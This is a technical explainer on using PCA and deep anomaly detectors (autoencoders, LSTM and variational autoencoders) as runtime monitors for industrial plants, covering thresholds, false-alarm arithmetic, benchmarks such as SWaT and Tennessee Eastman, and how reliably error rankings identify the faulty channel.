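# Deep anomaly detectors as runtime monitors for industrial and cyber-physical systems, and where they fail

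## Monitoring a plant from normal data alone, before deep learning

A runtime monitor is a program that watches a system while it operates and raises an alarm when the system's behaviour looks abnormal. Operators run such monitors on cyber-physical systems, such as refineries, water works, power stations, vehicles and spacecraft, where computers read sensors and drive valves, pumps and motors. Many of the newer monitors are deep anomaly detectors, which are neural networks with several layers, trained only on recordings of normal operation. Some raise an alarm when they reproduce a new set of sensor readings poorly, others when they estimate that the readings are improbable. The main kinds are autoencoders, generative adversarial networks and normalizing flows.

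By 1991, before deep anomaly detectors, chemical engineers were using linear algebra to monitor plants from normal data alone. Their method is simple enough to work through by hand, but it has a blind spot that some of the later neural versions also have.

### Why train on normal operation only

Examples of every fault, which a classifier would need for training, are rarely available from a plant. Smyth described this difficulty in the early 1990s, in *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems*, for the large antennas that NASA's Deep Space Network uses to track spacecraft. Such an antenna can fail in thousands of ways, each very unlikely, yet over any reasonable period some fault probably occurs.

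Suppose an antenna has 2,000 possible independent faults, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring in a given year. The chance of at least one fault in the year is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. But the operator would need 10,000 antenna-years, on average, to gather ten examples of any particular fault.

A classifier also has a problem that more data on the common faults does not fix. It divides all of its probability among the classes it knows, so it assigns even a reading unlike anything in training to one of them. Smyth saw this happen on a 34-metre antenna at Goldstone in California. The network there had learned the normal state and three common faults: a failed tachometer, a noisy tachometer and a short circuit in an amplifier. Between the eighth and tenth minutes of a test, before anyone had introduced a fault, the readings became abnormal, and the classifier assigned them to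 one of the three faults. A second version, which also modelled how probable the readings were given the training data, put the same stretch into an extra class for unknown states. Smyth later found large transients of unknown origin in the raw sensor data. Smyth also left known faults out of the training and then presented them in tests, and the second version detected each of them as unknown. The trial covered one antenna and a handful of conditions, but the same reasoning applies to other equipment.

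The engineer models normal operation and treats any departure from it as suspicious. The method in Nomikos and MacGregor's *Monitoring Batch Processes Using Multiway Principal Component Analysis* (1994) needed only a database of past successful batches. This is a great practical advantage, since every working plant already produces such data. In their review, *Statistical Process Control of Multivariate Processes* (1995), MacGregor and Kourti told engineers to build the model from periods when the plant performed well and to exclude any event they would want to detect later. They called the choice of this reference set critical. Any event left in it becomes part of the model of normal operation.

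A monitor built from normal data alone detects unfamiliar behaviour but cannot distinguish faults from healthy operation it has not seen before. A plant may have several normal regimes, meaning healthy, expected ways of operating, such as running at a particular load level or making a particular grade of product. If the reference data lack one of these regimes, the monitor flags it as it would flag a leak. The same happens after a regime shift, a healthy change in normal operation that occurs after training.

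### Scores, thresholds and the arithmetic of false alarms

A channel is the stream of readings from one sensor or actuator. The data should include actuator channels because feedback controllers can mask faults in the variables they control. MacGregor and Kourti point out that a feedback controller compensates for a disturbance in an important variable by adjusting a less important one, which moves the variation from the first to the second. If a heat exchanger slowly fouls, the controlled temperature may stay at its setpoint while the cooling valve gradually opens, so a monitor that reads only the temperature would miss the fault.

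Detectors often score a short stretch of consecutive readings, called a window, together. Smyth's system sampled the antenna 50 times a second and cut the data into windows of 200 samples, so it made one decision every four seconds. The detector computes an anomaly score for each reading or window, a single number that is higher the more suspicious the data look. The monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds a set value, called the threshold.

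With no faults to learn from, the engineer has to set the threshold from normal data too, usually at a high percentile of the scores on normal data held back from training. A threshold at the 99.9th percentile flags 0.1% of those readings by construction. The share of normal readings flagged is the monitor's false-positive rate, and it stays at 0.1% only while new normal data resemble the old. The estimate can also be imprecise from the start. For example, a week of normal operation with one decision every 30 seconds yields 20,160 scores, of which only about 20 lie above the 99.9th percentile.

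An alarm budget is the false-positive rate an operator decides in advance to tolerate. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) evaluates detectors at 0.1%, a rate meant to be manageable for control-room staff. A detector that makes one decision every 30 seconds makes 2,880 a day, so even a 0.1% rate gives about 3 false alarms a day, and a 1% rate gives about 29.

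Whether three false alarms a day are tolerable depends on how many true alarms come with them. Recall is the share of anomalous readings that the monitor flags, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. Suppose a plant has one fault a month, lasting one hour, and the monitor's recall is 80%. The monitor makes 120 decisions in that hour, so it raises 96 correct alarms. In the rest of a 30-day month it makes 86,280 decisions on normal readings. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, these produce about 86 false alarms, and precision is 96 / (96 + 86), or about 53%. At 1%, there are about 863 false alarms and precision drops to 10%.

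| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | False alarms a month | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.3 | 9 | 92% | 0.85 |
| 0.1% | 2.9 | 86 | 53% | 0.64 |
| 1% | 28.8 | 863 | 10% | 0.18 |

The table uses 80% recall at every threshold, which makes the stricter settings look better than they are, because a real detector misses more of the fault as the threshold rises. It also counts every flagged decision as a separate alarm. False alarms tend to come in bursts, because a plant changes slowly and neighbouring decisions are similar, so three in a day may all fall within the same minute and a half.

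The last column is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two numbers, so high recall alone does not give a detector a good F1. Like precision, F1 depends on how common faults are in the test data. If a tenth of all readings were anomalous, far more than in any healthy plant, the detector in the bottom row would have a precision of 90% and an F1 of 0.85 with the same recall and false-positive rate.

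Researchers also report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous reading scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. The AUC doesn't depend on how common faults are, but it averages over thresholds that no operator would choose. If the bottom-row detector's curve runs straight from its point at a 1% false-positive rate to the corner where everything is flagged, its AUC is just under 0.90, which looks respectable even though nine in ten of its alarms are false.

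The opposite danger is a silent failure, in which the monitor runs and looks healthy but no longer reacts to faults it should catch. This can happen when the threshold is far too high or the score has stopped responding to the plant. Silent failures attract less attention because they raise no false alarms, and from the control room the monitor looks the same as a good one on a healthy plant.

An engineer can estimate the false-positive rate from normal data, but estimating recall requires examples of faults. These seldom come from working plants because attacking a live process can damage it and companies are reluctant to share their data, according to Conti, Donadel and Turrin (2021) in *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research*. Researchers therefore use a few substitutes. The oldest is the Tennessee Eastman simulator, which Downs and Vogel (1993)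 provided as a set of Fortran routines in *A plant-wide industrial process control problem*. It models a chemical plant with 41 measurements and 12 valves. According to Bathelt, Ricker and Jelali (2015) in *Revision of the Tennessee Eastman Process Model*, Downs and Vogel based it on a real process and included 20 disturbances that users can switch on.

Three testbeds supply data from physical equipment, and the centre iTrust runs two of them, SWaT and WADI. SWaT is a small water-treatment plant in Singapore. iTrust's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* lists 51 sensors and actuators, 7 days of normal operation and 4 days with 41 attacks. WADI is a water-distribution network. iTrust's *Water Distribution (WaDi)* lists 123 sensors and actuators, 14 normal days and 2 days with 15 attacks. In 2019 iTrust removed some WADI readings because the plant had been unstable for parts of the run. *HAI 1.0*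 (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) introduced the third testbed, HAI, which joins a turbine, a boiler and a water-treatment system through a simulator.

### Principal component monitoring

In a typical control room in the 1980s, computers collected hundreds or thousands of values every few seconds, but operating staff watched only a few of them. *Multivariate statistical monitoring of process operating performance* (Kresta, MacGregor and Marlin, 1991) described this as "data overload". Each variable the staff watched usually had its own chart, with an upper and a lower limit.

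Charting each variable separately misses any fault that shows up only in the relation between variables. MacGregor and Kourti illustrate this with two measures of product quality that normally move in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.94. One lot is well within the limits on both charts, but a customer complains about it while accepting other lots with values much further from target. When the two measures are plotted against each other, the good lots form a narrow tilted ellipse and the bad lot lies outside it.

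Using many charts also raises the chance of a false alarm. In *Comparison of Multivariate and Univariate Statistical Process Control and Monitoring Methods*, Leger, Garland and colleagues monitored a simple 11-variable process with two charts instead of 11. If 11 charts each have a false-positive rate of 1% and err independently, at least one will give a false alarm on 10.5% of normal readings.

The method that Kresta and colleagues helped establish uses principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way of finding the few directions along which data vary most. Channels in a plant are strongly correlated because only a few underlying events drive the process at any time, and all the sensors reflect them. A few directions can therefore describe hundreds of channels.

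The engineer first rescales each channel of the reference data to mean 0 and variance 1, so that a pressure in kilopascals does not dominate a temperature in degrees just because of its units. The first principal component is the direction of greatest variance, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variance that is uncorrelated with the earlier ones. These directions p₁, p₂, … are the eigenvectors of the channels' covariance matrix, and the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along them. The engineer keeps the first A directions and discards the others as noise. To choose A, the engineer can fit the model on part of the data and check how well it predicts the rest.

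A new reading x then goes through the model as follows. Its score on each retained direction is tᵢ = pᵢ · x, the distance it lies along that direction. Adding up the retained directions, each multiplied by its score, gives the model's reproduction x̂ of the reading. The residual x − x̂ is the channel-by-channel difference between what the sensors measured and what the model reproduced. Two numbers summarise the result:

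SPE = (x₁ − x̂₁)² + (x₂ − x̂₂)² + … over all channels

T² = t₁²/λ₁ + t₂²/λ₂ + … + t_A²/λ_A

SPE, the squared prediction error, is the squared distance from the reading to the subspace that the retained directions span. Dividing SPE by the number of channels gives what the neural literature calls the reconstruction error. T², or Hotelling's T-squared, measures the distance from the normal mean within the subspace, with each direction scaled by its usual spread. Control charts of T² go back to Harold Hotelling's 1947 work on testing bombsights. The engineer derives separate upper limits for SPE and T² from the reference data.

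An example with two sensors shows why both are necessary. Two thermometers on the same vessel, each rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, might have a correlation of 0.95. The first principal direction is (1, 1)/√2, along which both readings rise together, and its variance is 1.95. The second is (1, −1)/√2, along which they disagree, and its variance is 0.05. A model that keeps only the first direction retains 97.5% of the variance, and a normal reading has an average SPE of 0.05.

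In the reading (1, −1), each thermometer is one standard deviation from its mean. A healthy sensor is at least that far from its mean about a third of the time, so neither reading would trip an alarm alone. The score on the retained direction is zero, so T² is also zero and the model reproduces the reading as (0, 0). The SPE is therefore 1² + 1² = 2, which is 40 times the normal mean. If normal readings follow a bell curve, 99.9% of them have an SPE below 0.54, so the monitor easily catches this one through the SPE alone.

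At a reading of (6, 6), the vessel is six standard deviations too hot and both thermometers show it. The score is 12/√2, about 8.5, and the model reproduces the reading as exactly (6, 6), so the SPE is zero. The direction the model learned from the normal data extends indefinitely, so the model reproduces any point along it without error, even one far from every normal reading. Only T² catches the fault, with a value of 72/1.95, about 37, against a 99.9% limit of roughly 11.

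A conventional alarm limit on either thermometer would also have caught this case. Reconstruction error from a nonlinear network can miss the point (6, 6) too, and a monitor that uses only reconstruction error has no T² to detect it.

With two sensors, a single T² chart that keeps both directions would be a better monitor than splitting the distance in two. T² comes to 40 for (1, −1) and 37 for (6, 6), so the chart catches both. With hundreds of correlated channels, the last eigenvalues are close to zero, and their directions describe little besides sensor noise. Dividing by these eigenvalues magnifies deviations that have almost no effect on the plant, and each one can set off an alarm. Often the covariance matrix cannot even be inverted. Leaving those directions out of T² and summing the squared deviations along them without weights in the SPE avoids both problems.

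After an alarm, the residual gives a hint about the cause. MacGregor and Kourti demonstrated this on a simulated polyethylene reactor using partial least squares, a close relative of PCA that picks directions that also predict product quality. When the second section of the reactor began to foul, both charts exceeded their limits before laboratory measurements of the product would have been available. The largest contributions to the SPE came from the temperature of the mixture leaving that section and the temperature of the coolant entering its jacket, which would lead an operator to suspect poor heat transfer.

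The residuals may not identify the faulty sensor. Suppose one of the two thermometers drifts by one standard deviation while the other stays put, so that the reading is (1, 0). The model reproduces it as (0.5, 0.5), leaving a residual of (0.5, −0.5). The SPE of 0.5 is above a 99% limit of 0.33, so a monitor using that limit detects a drift that would be small for either sensor alone. But the two residuals are equal in size, so they don't show which thermometer has drifted. MacGregor and Kourti noted that contribution plots narrow the search for a cause but don't settle it.

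MacGregor and Kourti's evidence from a real plant is encouraging but limited to 25 batches from an industrial polymerisation reactor, each with 10 variables recorded at 83 points in time. The producer had judged two of the batches bad. MacGregor and Kourti built a model from the 23 good batches, then ran the bad ones through it as if they were live. In one, nearly every point was outside the 95% limit on SPE, and T² exceeded its limit after 15 time intervals. The other also crossed both limits early in the run. Quality measurements normally arrive several hours after a batch ends, so the warning would have been useful. They presented the work as a feasibility study and advised using more than 50 good batches to set reliable limits.

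According to Blakely, the method is still in service at plant scale. In tests at a working sodium facility, the neural detectors ranked lowest.

### The first neural versions

PCA fits straight lines and flat planes to the data. Where the true relation between channels is curved, the plane fits badly, and the monitor's normal region has to include a lot of space where no normal data fall. Kramer (1991), in *Nonlinear Principal Component Analysis Using Autoassociative Neural Networks*, proposed fitting a curved surface with a neural network instead.

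Kramer's network is trained to reproduce its input reading at its output. All the information has to pass through a bottleneck, a middle layer with fewer nodes than there are channels, which prevents the network from simply copying the reading. A layer of nonlinear nodes before the bottleneck compresses the reading, and another after it restores the reading to full size. Training adjusts the connections to minimise the total squared difference between input and output. PCA minimises the same quantity, and a network with only a single hidden layer of linear nodes is equivalent to PCA. Engineers would now call Kramer's design an autoencoder.

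Kramer tested the bottleneck network on 100 points from a circle of radius 0.8. The angle alone determines both coordinates, but the linear correlation between them is essentially zero. PCA with one component left a total squared error of 27.8. A network with one bottleneck node and four nodes in each adjacent layer left 0.348, about an eightieth as much. A network with a single hidden layer of nonlinear nodes left 26.4, only slightly less than PCA, so the improvement came from the extra layers.

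A linear monitor such as PCA can rate an impossible reading as more normal than any real one, which is a worse problem for monitoring than the large error on the circle. If a plant's normal readings all lie on the circle, the plant never enters the state at the centre. But PCA places that state at the mean of the data, where SPE and T² are both zero. A network that has learned the circle would reproduce the centre as a point near the rim, with a squared error of around 0.64.

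Kramer listed fault detection and sensor validation among the network's uses but mainly intended it for data compression. Kramer wrote that after training "the combined network no longer has any utility", and advised splitting it and keeping the half that compresses the data. A monitor needs both halves because it raises an alarm by comparing the network's output with its input.

Malthouse, in *Limitations of Nonlinear PCA as performed with Generic Neural Networks*, pointed out that the curved fit has a larger approximation error than necessary because the compressing half of the network is a continuous function. Any continuous function from a circle, such as the one in Kramer's example, to a single number gives the same value to some pair of opposite points. The network must therefore produce the same output for both points, and for at least one of them that output is off by 0.8 or more,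 the radius of Kramer's circle. The region of large error can be narrow enough to fall between 100 training points, which would explain why Kramer's total error was so small. In operation, a healthy reading in that region would cause a false alarm.

Other researchers modelled normal operation with a probability density instead of a surface. The density at a reading is how much probability the model places around it. Its logarithm, the log-likelihood, is easier to compute with, and a low value marks the reading as suspicious. Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, used density to check a neural network's answers rather than to find faults. A network that estimates oil flow in a pipeline can go wrong when its inputs differ from its training data, so Bishop measured the novelty of each input and related it to the reliability of the network's answer. Roberts and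 Tarassenko (1994), in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, fitted a mixture of bell curves to normal states of a system and used it to detect epileptic seizures in a medical recording. Smyth's class for unknown antenna states used the same type of mixture.

A density model can flag (6, 6), because a bell curve fitted to the normal data gives that point almost no probability. A mixture of bell curves can also give low probability to the middle of a circle of normal data. But densities become harder to estimate as channels are added. If the range of each channel is divided into ten bins, two channels give 100 cells and twelve give a trillion, nearly all of them empty however long the plant runs. Smyth had twelve features for every window but used only two of them in the density model, those that looked most sensitive to change, so the model would have missed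 a fault that didn't affect those two.

Another limit of linear monitors, which none of this early work removed, is that they can fail when a plant has more than one normal regime. MacGregor and Kourti show data from 350 hours at a mineral-processing plant, in which the readings of one unit fall into three separate clusters, each from a different operating condition. T² measures distance from a single mean, and the mean of three clusters can lie in a gap where the plant has never run. The monitor would then give its lowest anomaly scores to readings in that gap. An engineer can fit one model to each regime, provided that someone knows the regimes and the monitor can identify the current one.

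Ordinary PCA also ignores time. It scores each reading separately, so it can miss an oscillation in a control loop if every individual reading is normal. The standard remedy is to add earlier readings as extra columns. For a plant with 51 channels, a window of 60 readings produces 3,060 columns and a covariance matrix with about 4.7 million distinct entries to estimate.

A larger network could in principle handle curved relations, several regimes and long windows at once, but in 1991 there was too little data and computing power for this. Kramer warned that a network needs fewer adjustable parameters than there are numbers in its training set, or it learns the noise. One of Kramer's tests, on a simulated reactor, came near that limit, with 1,338 parameters for 2,500 numbers. The approach remained in limited use. In *Early Warning of Gas Turbine Failure by Nonlinear Feature Extraction* (2011),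 Palmé, Breuhaus and colleagues applied an autoassociative network of this type to operating data from a real gas turbine that included a compressor failure.

MacGregor and Kourti doubted that monitoring often needs nonlinear models. They argued that a linear model is usually sufficient near a single operating point, and that even a batch process becomes nearly linear once its average trajectory is subtracted. They allowed that predicting product quality across a wide range of operating regions might require nonlinear models. By that reasoning, a deep network can improve little on a linear model in a plant that makes one product at a steady load. It is more likely to help in a plant that changes load or product every few days, but there it is also harder to collect a reference set that covers all normal operation.

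## Autoencoders as monitors, from 2014

Kramer intended his 1991 bottleneck network mainly for compressing data. In *Anomaly Detection Using Autoencoders with Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*, Sakurada and Yairi (2014) used the same kind of network to monitor spacecraft telemetry. They compared it with ordinary PCA and kernel PCA, an older nonlinear extension, on real telemetry and on artificial data from the Lorenz system, a set of three equations with chaotic solutions. The autoencoder detected subtle anomalies that ordinary PCA missed and needed far less computation than kernel PCA.

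### How an engineer builds one

The autoencoder's first half, the encoder f, compresses a window x into the code z = f(x), the numbers at the bottleneck. Its second half, the decoder g, turns the code into the reproduction x̂ = g(z).

In *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2019) settled on a small autoencoder after trying several more elaborate ones. It first expands the window into a wider layer to represent more complicated relations, then compresses it into a code half the size of the input and expands it again. For a plant with 50 channels and windows of ten readings, if the wide layer is three times the size of the input, the layers have 500, 1,500, 250 and 500 nodes, with about 1.25 million adjustable weights between them. A week of normal operation, with each channel read every five seconds, supplies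 about 6 million numbers, so even this network meets Kramer's rule of having fewer parameters than training numbers.

Training starts from random weights. The training program runs normal windows through the network and adds up the squared errors:

E = ‖x₁ − g(f(x₁))‖² + ‖x₂ − g(f(x₂))‖² + … over all normal training windows

It then adjusts every weight slightly to lower E, and repeats this many thousands of times. The engineer holds back some normal windows and stops training when the error on them no longer falls, because after that the network is mostly learning noise.

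In operation, the anomaly score of a new window is its reconstruction error. The engineer sets the threshold from normal windows held back from training, as with PCA. Kravchik and Shabtai also require the score to stay above the threshold for a minimum time, so that a momentary spike does not raise an alarm. They decide how many false alarms to accept on the held-back data, then search for the lowest combination of threshold and minimum time that stays within that number.

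A common variant is the denoising autoencoder. The engineer adds random noise to each training window but trains the network to output the clean original, which makes it less likely to learn to copy its input. Sakurada and Yairi found that this improved detection.

All of these monitors rely on the assumption that the network will poorly reproduce whatever it was not trained on. An and Cho (2015), in *Variational Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection using Reconstruction Probability*, stated as fact that the trained network reconstructs normal data very well and fails on anomalies it has not encountered. *Anomaly scores for generative models* (2019) explained the assumption geometrically. Normal data lie on a curved surface within the space of all possible readings, the network learns to reproduce points on that surface, and one "further assumes" that anomalies lie off it.

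Training does not enforce this, because E contains only normal windows. A network that reproduced every possible fault perfectly would have just as low a loss as one that reproduced none. The bottleneck makes perfect copying difficult, but a linear model in the two-thermometer example reproduced (6, 6) exactly, and researchers have since proved that nonlinear networks can fail in the same way.

### Recurrent networks

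The network above takes a window as one long list of numbers, with separate weights for each reading. A recurrent network processes the window one reading at a time, using the same weights at every step to update an internal state. Malhotra, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2016), in *LSTM-based Encoder-Decoder for Multi-sensor Anomaly Detection*, built an autoencoder from two recurrent networks of a type called long short-term memory (LSTM), which can retain information over many steps.

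The encoder processes the window from start to finish, and its final state serves as the code. The decoder starts from that state and reproduces the window backwards, from the last reading to the first, feeding each reading it produces into the next step. Training minimises the same sum of squared errors as before. For the anomaly score, Malhotra and colleagues collected the absolute errors e on held-back normal data and fitted a bell curve with mean μ and covariance Σ. The score of a new reading is

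a = (e − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ)

This is Hotelling's T² again, applied to the errors instead of the readings. A channel that the network always reproduces poorly therefore needs a larger error than the others to count as anomalous.

The design was meant for machines whose behaviour is hard to forecast. Many earlier detectors predicted the next reading and used the prediction error as the score. That fails on an earth digger, where the operator moves the controls at will and no sensor records the load. An autoencoder receives the whole window as input, including the operator's latest move, so it does not need to predict what comes next.

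Their tests on two engine applications support this. In one, the external control had only two positions, and a forecasting network did better than the autoencoder. In the other, the control changed constantly, and the autoencoder did better, with a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.18, against 0.03 and 0.07 for the forecasting network. The forecasting network also did better on data from a space shuttle valve and on a year of electricity demand.

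The labels were inexact, so a recall of 0.18 is not necessarily poor. The team knew only the date of each repair, so they labelled the last few runs before it as anomalous and the first few after it as normal. Most of a run before a repair may look healthy. They evaluated the autoencoder with a variant of F1 that gives recall very little weight. It scored 0.93, whereas its ordinary F1 would be about 0.30.

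Two details limit what the engine tests show about monitoring many sensors. The team first reduced the 12 sensors to their first principal component, which kept 72% of the variance in the predictable application and 61% in the other, so the network received a single channel. Each window had only 30 readings while the encoder's state had 40 or 90 numbers, so the code was larger than the window, and the size of the bottleneck could not have been what stopped the network from copying its input.

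### Variational autoencoders and reconstruction probability

An ordinary autoencoder produces one code and one reproduction for each window. The variational autoencoder that An and Cho used for anomaly detection produces probability distributions instead. Its encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each number in the code, which define a distribution q(z|x) over possible codes. The decoder takes a code drawn at random from this distribution and outputs a mean and a variance for every channel, which define a distribution p(x|z) over possible readings.

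Training maximises this quantity over the normal data:

average of log p(x|z) over codes drawn from q(z|x) − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

The average is high when the decoder assigns high density to the original reading, so it replaces the reconstruction error. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution differs from another. Here p(z) is a fixed bell curve, and subtracting the divergence keeps the codes for normal data close to it. The expression is a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the reading, which takes too much computation to evaluate directly.

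The monitor scores each new reading by its reconstruction probability. It draws several codes for the reading, computes a mean and a variance for each channel from each code, and averages the density of the actual reading under the resulting normal distributions. A low score raises an alarm.

Its advantage over squared error comes from the variances. Suppose the decoder predicts a temperature of 70 with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a flow of 100 with a standard deviation of 8, and both measurements are off by 2. The temperature is off by four standard deviations, which cuts its density to about 1/3,000 of the peak. The flow is off by a quarter of a standard deviation, which cuts its density by only 3%. Rescaling the channels in advance would partly correct for their different spreads, but it fixes one scale per channel, whereas the decoder can give the flow a wide spread during start-up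 and a narrow one at steady load.

An and Cho also claimed that thresholds become objective, because a probability of 1% means the same in any data set. This is wrong for sensor readings, because their score is a probability density, which depends on the units and can exceed 1. For example, a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a peak density of about 4. An engineer still has to set the threshold using data from normal operation.

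The reconstruction probability does not measure how probable a reading is, because it leaves out the KL term, which would penalise a code far from all the normal ones. A reading such as (6, 6) can therefore get a high reconstruction probability if the decoder reproduces it almost perfectly from an extreme code.

An and Cho tested their method on handwritten digits and records of network intrusions, not on plant data, and found that it outperformed ordinary autoencoders and PCA. Su, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust anomaly detection for multivariate time series through stochastic recurrent neural network*, extended the method to equipment such as servers, spacecraft and engines. Their system, OmniAnomaly, combines a variational autoencoder with a gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative of the LSTM, so that the distributions at each moment depend on what came before. It also uses reconstruction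 probability as its anomaly score.

Variational autoencoders did not always outperform ordinary ones. Kravchik and Shabtai compared the two on BATADAL, a simulated water-distribution network with hourly readings of 43 variables and seven attacks in the test period. With windows of one to seven readings, the ordinary autoencoder had an average F1 of 0.86 to 0.89, and the variational one 0.69 to 0.77. They attributed the difference to the variational autoencoder's less precise reconstruction of its input.

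### Why industry took them up, and how they compared with PCA

Autoencoders can be trained without examples of faults, which is most useful for well-maintained machines because they provide few such examples. Malhotra and colleagues point out that regularly serviced machines often go to the workshop before any anomaly appears in their readings. PCA doesn't need fault examples either, but it can't model nonlinear relations, and it handles time only by including earlier readings as extra columns.

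Autoencoders also don't need equations describing the plant. Engineers can monitor a plant by comparing its measurements with a simulation, but an accurate simulation takes detailed knowledge of the process and must be rebuilt for each plant. In the BATADAL competition, one team reconstructed the parameters of the simulated network and reached an F1 of 0.97. Kravchik and Shabtai's autoencoder reached 0.92 without any such knowledge, and they argued that the winning approach would not work on a real network, where nobody has the simulator's parameters.

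The case for nonlinear models was weaker than expected. Kravchik and Shabtai included PCA as a baseline and were "very surprised" by how well it did. They ran it on single readings and on windows, scoring it in the same way as the networks:

| Method (Kravchik and Shabtai) | F1 on SWaT | F1 on BATADAL |
|---|---|---|
| PCA, single readings | 0.817 | 0.875 |
| PCA, windows of 7 readings | 0.879 | 0.600 |
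| Autoencoder | 0.844 | 0.919 |
| Autoencoder on frequencies | 0.873 | 0.937 |

The last row uses the strength of each channel's main oscillations in place of the raw readings. On SWaT, the real water-treatment plant, PCA on windows beat every network in the comparison. That result is a little optimistic because it uses a window length of seven, the best of the ten they tried, but PCA also beat the plain autoencoder at every length from four upwards. They suggest that many relations between SWaT's channels are linear, which agrees with MacGregor and Kourti's 1995 argument about plants near a single operating point. On BATADAL the order was reversed, and longer windows made PCA much worse.

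These scores are probably higher than an operator would have seen. Many SWaT channels behaved differently in the test period than in training, and Kravchik and Shabtai removed the worst because they would have caused many false alarms. They identified these channels by comparing the training and test data, which an operator could not have done beforehand. On WADI they removed twelve channels as unstable. BATADAL, which is simulated, had only one such channel, and they saw this difference as a reason for caution about results from simulations.

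The largest early comparison nevertheless used simulated data. In *Deep Anomaly Detection on Tennessee Eastman Process Data*, Hartung, Franks and colleagues (2023) tested 27 deep detectors on the simulated chemical plant. A generative adversarial network ranked first, with an F1 of 0.970, but three autoencoders came next, with 0.951 to 0.963. Reconstruction methods did best on average, ahead of generative methods (among which the team counted variational autoencoders) and forecasting methods. The team named reconstruction the method of choice for chemical process data.

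An untrained baseline casts doubt on that recommendation. The team included an LSTM autoencoder with random weights, and it ranked 11th of 27, with an F1 of 0.9333. Seven trained methods had the same F1 to four decimal places. This is hard to explain unless their best thresholds led to nearly the same decisions, for example flagging almost every reading in a test set where most readings are faulty. A benchmark on which an untrained model outranks more than half the methods is little help in choosing among them. Hartung and colleagues noted that all the methods scored high, perhaps because the faults were synthetic, and expected real plants to be considerably harder.

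### Whether the errors point to the fault

Since a network reproduces every channel, it gives an error for each one, and the largest error suggests where to look. In SWaT's first attack, the attackers opened a valve to overfill a tank. Kravchik and Shabtai's forecasting network flagged the valve, the flow through it, the tank's water level and a pump, which would be enough to lead an operator to the right tank.

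Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, tested such pointers much more widely (ICS stands for industrial control systems). Earlier studies had checked ten attacks or fewer. Fung and colleagues used 156 manipulations of single sensors or actuators, from SWaT, WADI and the Tennessee Eastman simulator. Their three deep networks forecast the next reading instead of reproducing the current one, but an operator would rank the channels by error in the same way. For each attack that a network detected, they ranked the channels at the moment of the alarm:

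| Network (Fung and colleagues) | Manipulated channel ranked first | In the top five | In the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 39% | 57% | 68% |
| Gated recurrent unit | 30% | 63% | 72% |
| LSTM | 24% | 55% | 66% |

The manipulated channel ranked first much more often than it would by chance, but less than half the time. On average it ranked 14% to 19% of the way down the list, or seventh to tenth in a plant with 51 channels.

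Delay explains part of this. In SWaT's tenth attack, the attackers raised the reading of a chemical sensor, which made the controller shut down a filtration sequence. The error on that sensor was too small to trigger an alarm. The alarm came more than 100 seconds later, after other parts of the plant had reacted, and by then the largest errors were in those parts. Kravchik and Shabtai had described a more basic limit. The controllers act within milliseconds, but the plant records one reading per second, so a cause and its effect can appear in the same row of data.

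Ranking channels by error also worked better for manipulated sensors, which landed about 15% to 16% of the way down the list, than for manipulated actuators, which landed more than 30% down. An autoencoder has a further difficulty that a pure forecaster doesn't, because it uses the faulty reading to produce its estimate. In the two-sensor example, the drifting thermometer shifted both reproduced values and left equal residuals on the two channels.

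Fung and colleagues tried more elaborate ways to trace an alarm to its source, including several developed to explain image classifiers. At the moment of the alarm, these did worse than ranking by error. LEMNA, the best of them, was more accurate than the error ranking when the window started exactly when the attack did, but an operator doesn't know when an attack started. A weighted combination of three methods did better than any of the three alone.

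The team asked seven people who work with industrial control systems to rate hypothetical lists of suspect channels from 1 (not at all useful) to 5 (extremely useful). A five-channel list that misses the responsible channel 10% of the time averaged 4.1, and one that misses it half the time averaged 1.6. Five-channel lists made by ranking channels by error missed it 37% to 45% of the time. Seven people are a very small sample, but operators seem to want much more accurate lists than the networks delivered.

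### How averaging hides a fault in one channel

Most autoencoder monitors average the squared errors over all channels to get a single score, which can hide a fault that affects only one channel in a large plant. In a plant with 50 channels, each rescaled to variance 1, a fault that moves one channel three standard deviations from the value the network reproduces gives a squared error of 9 on that channel. This adds 9/50 = 0.18 to the mean error. In a plant with 143 channels, the same fault adds 9/143, or about 0.06.

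If the mean error during normal operation has a standard deviation of 0.05 in both plants, the fault raises the score by 3.6 standard deviations in the smaller plant and 1.3 in the larger one. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would put the threshold about three standard deviations above the normal mean, so the monitor detects the fault in the smaller plant but misses it in the larger one.

The normal error might vary less in the larger plant, since averaging more channels reduces independent noise. If the errors were fully independent, the standard deviation would fall from 0.05 to 0.03, and the fault would still raise the score by only 2.1 standard deviations. But the errors are not independent, because a change of load disturbs many channels at once. Averaging over time dilutes the fault further. If the fault affects only one reading in a window of ten, its contribution shrinks tenfold.

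Scoring a reading by only its largest few errors avoids this problem. If the score is the average of the five largest squared errors, the faulty channel contributes 9/5 = 1.8 to it, however many channels the plant has. The largest normal errors also grow as channels are added, but slowly. Suppose that normal errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3. On 99.9% of readings, the largest squared error then stays below 1.6 with 50 channels and below 1.8 with 143, both far below the faulty channel's 9.

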